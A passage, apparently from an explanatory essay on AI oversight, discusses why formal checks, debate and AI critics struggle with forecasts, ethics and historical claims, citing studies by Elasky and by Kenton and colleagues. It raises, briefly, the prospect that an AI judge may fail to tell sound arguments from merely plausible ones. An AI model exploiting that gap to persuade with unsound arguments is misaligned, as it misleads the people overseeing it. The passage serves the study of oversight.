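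Forecasts have a similar gap. A computer can check that a prediction follows from a model of the economy, but only the outcome can show whether the economy behaves like the model. Ethical claims may have no such outcome. Two people who disagree about whether a rich country should admit more refugees can each make a valid argument from premises the other rejects. Formalizing the arguments would help by showing exactly where the two people disagree, but a grader would still not know whose premises to accept.

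Debate and critics don't require formal statements, so they can at least be tried on such questions. A historical claim with many independent sources is stable and should do well. A claim that rests on one person's testimony quickly comes down to a single question, which the judge may have no way to answer. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will help with scientific proposals and other open-ended work by pointing out hidden assumptions, but they tested critics only on programming and logic. Kenton and colleagues, who tested only mathematics, say the most critical open question is whether their results carry over to fields without verifiable answers. They expect that an AI judge there would find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that merely sounds plausible.
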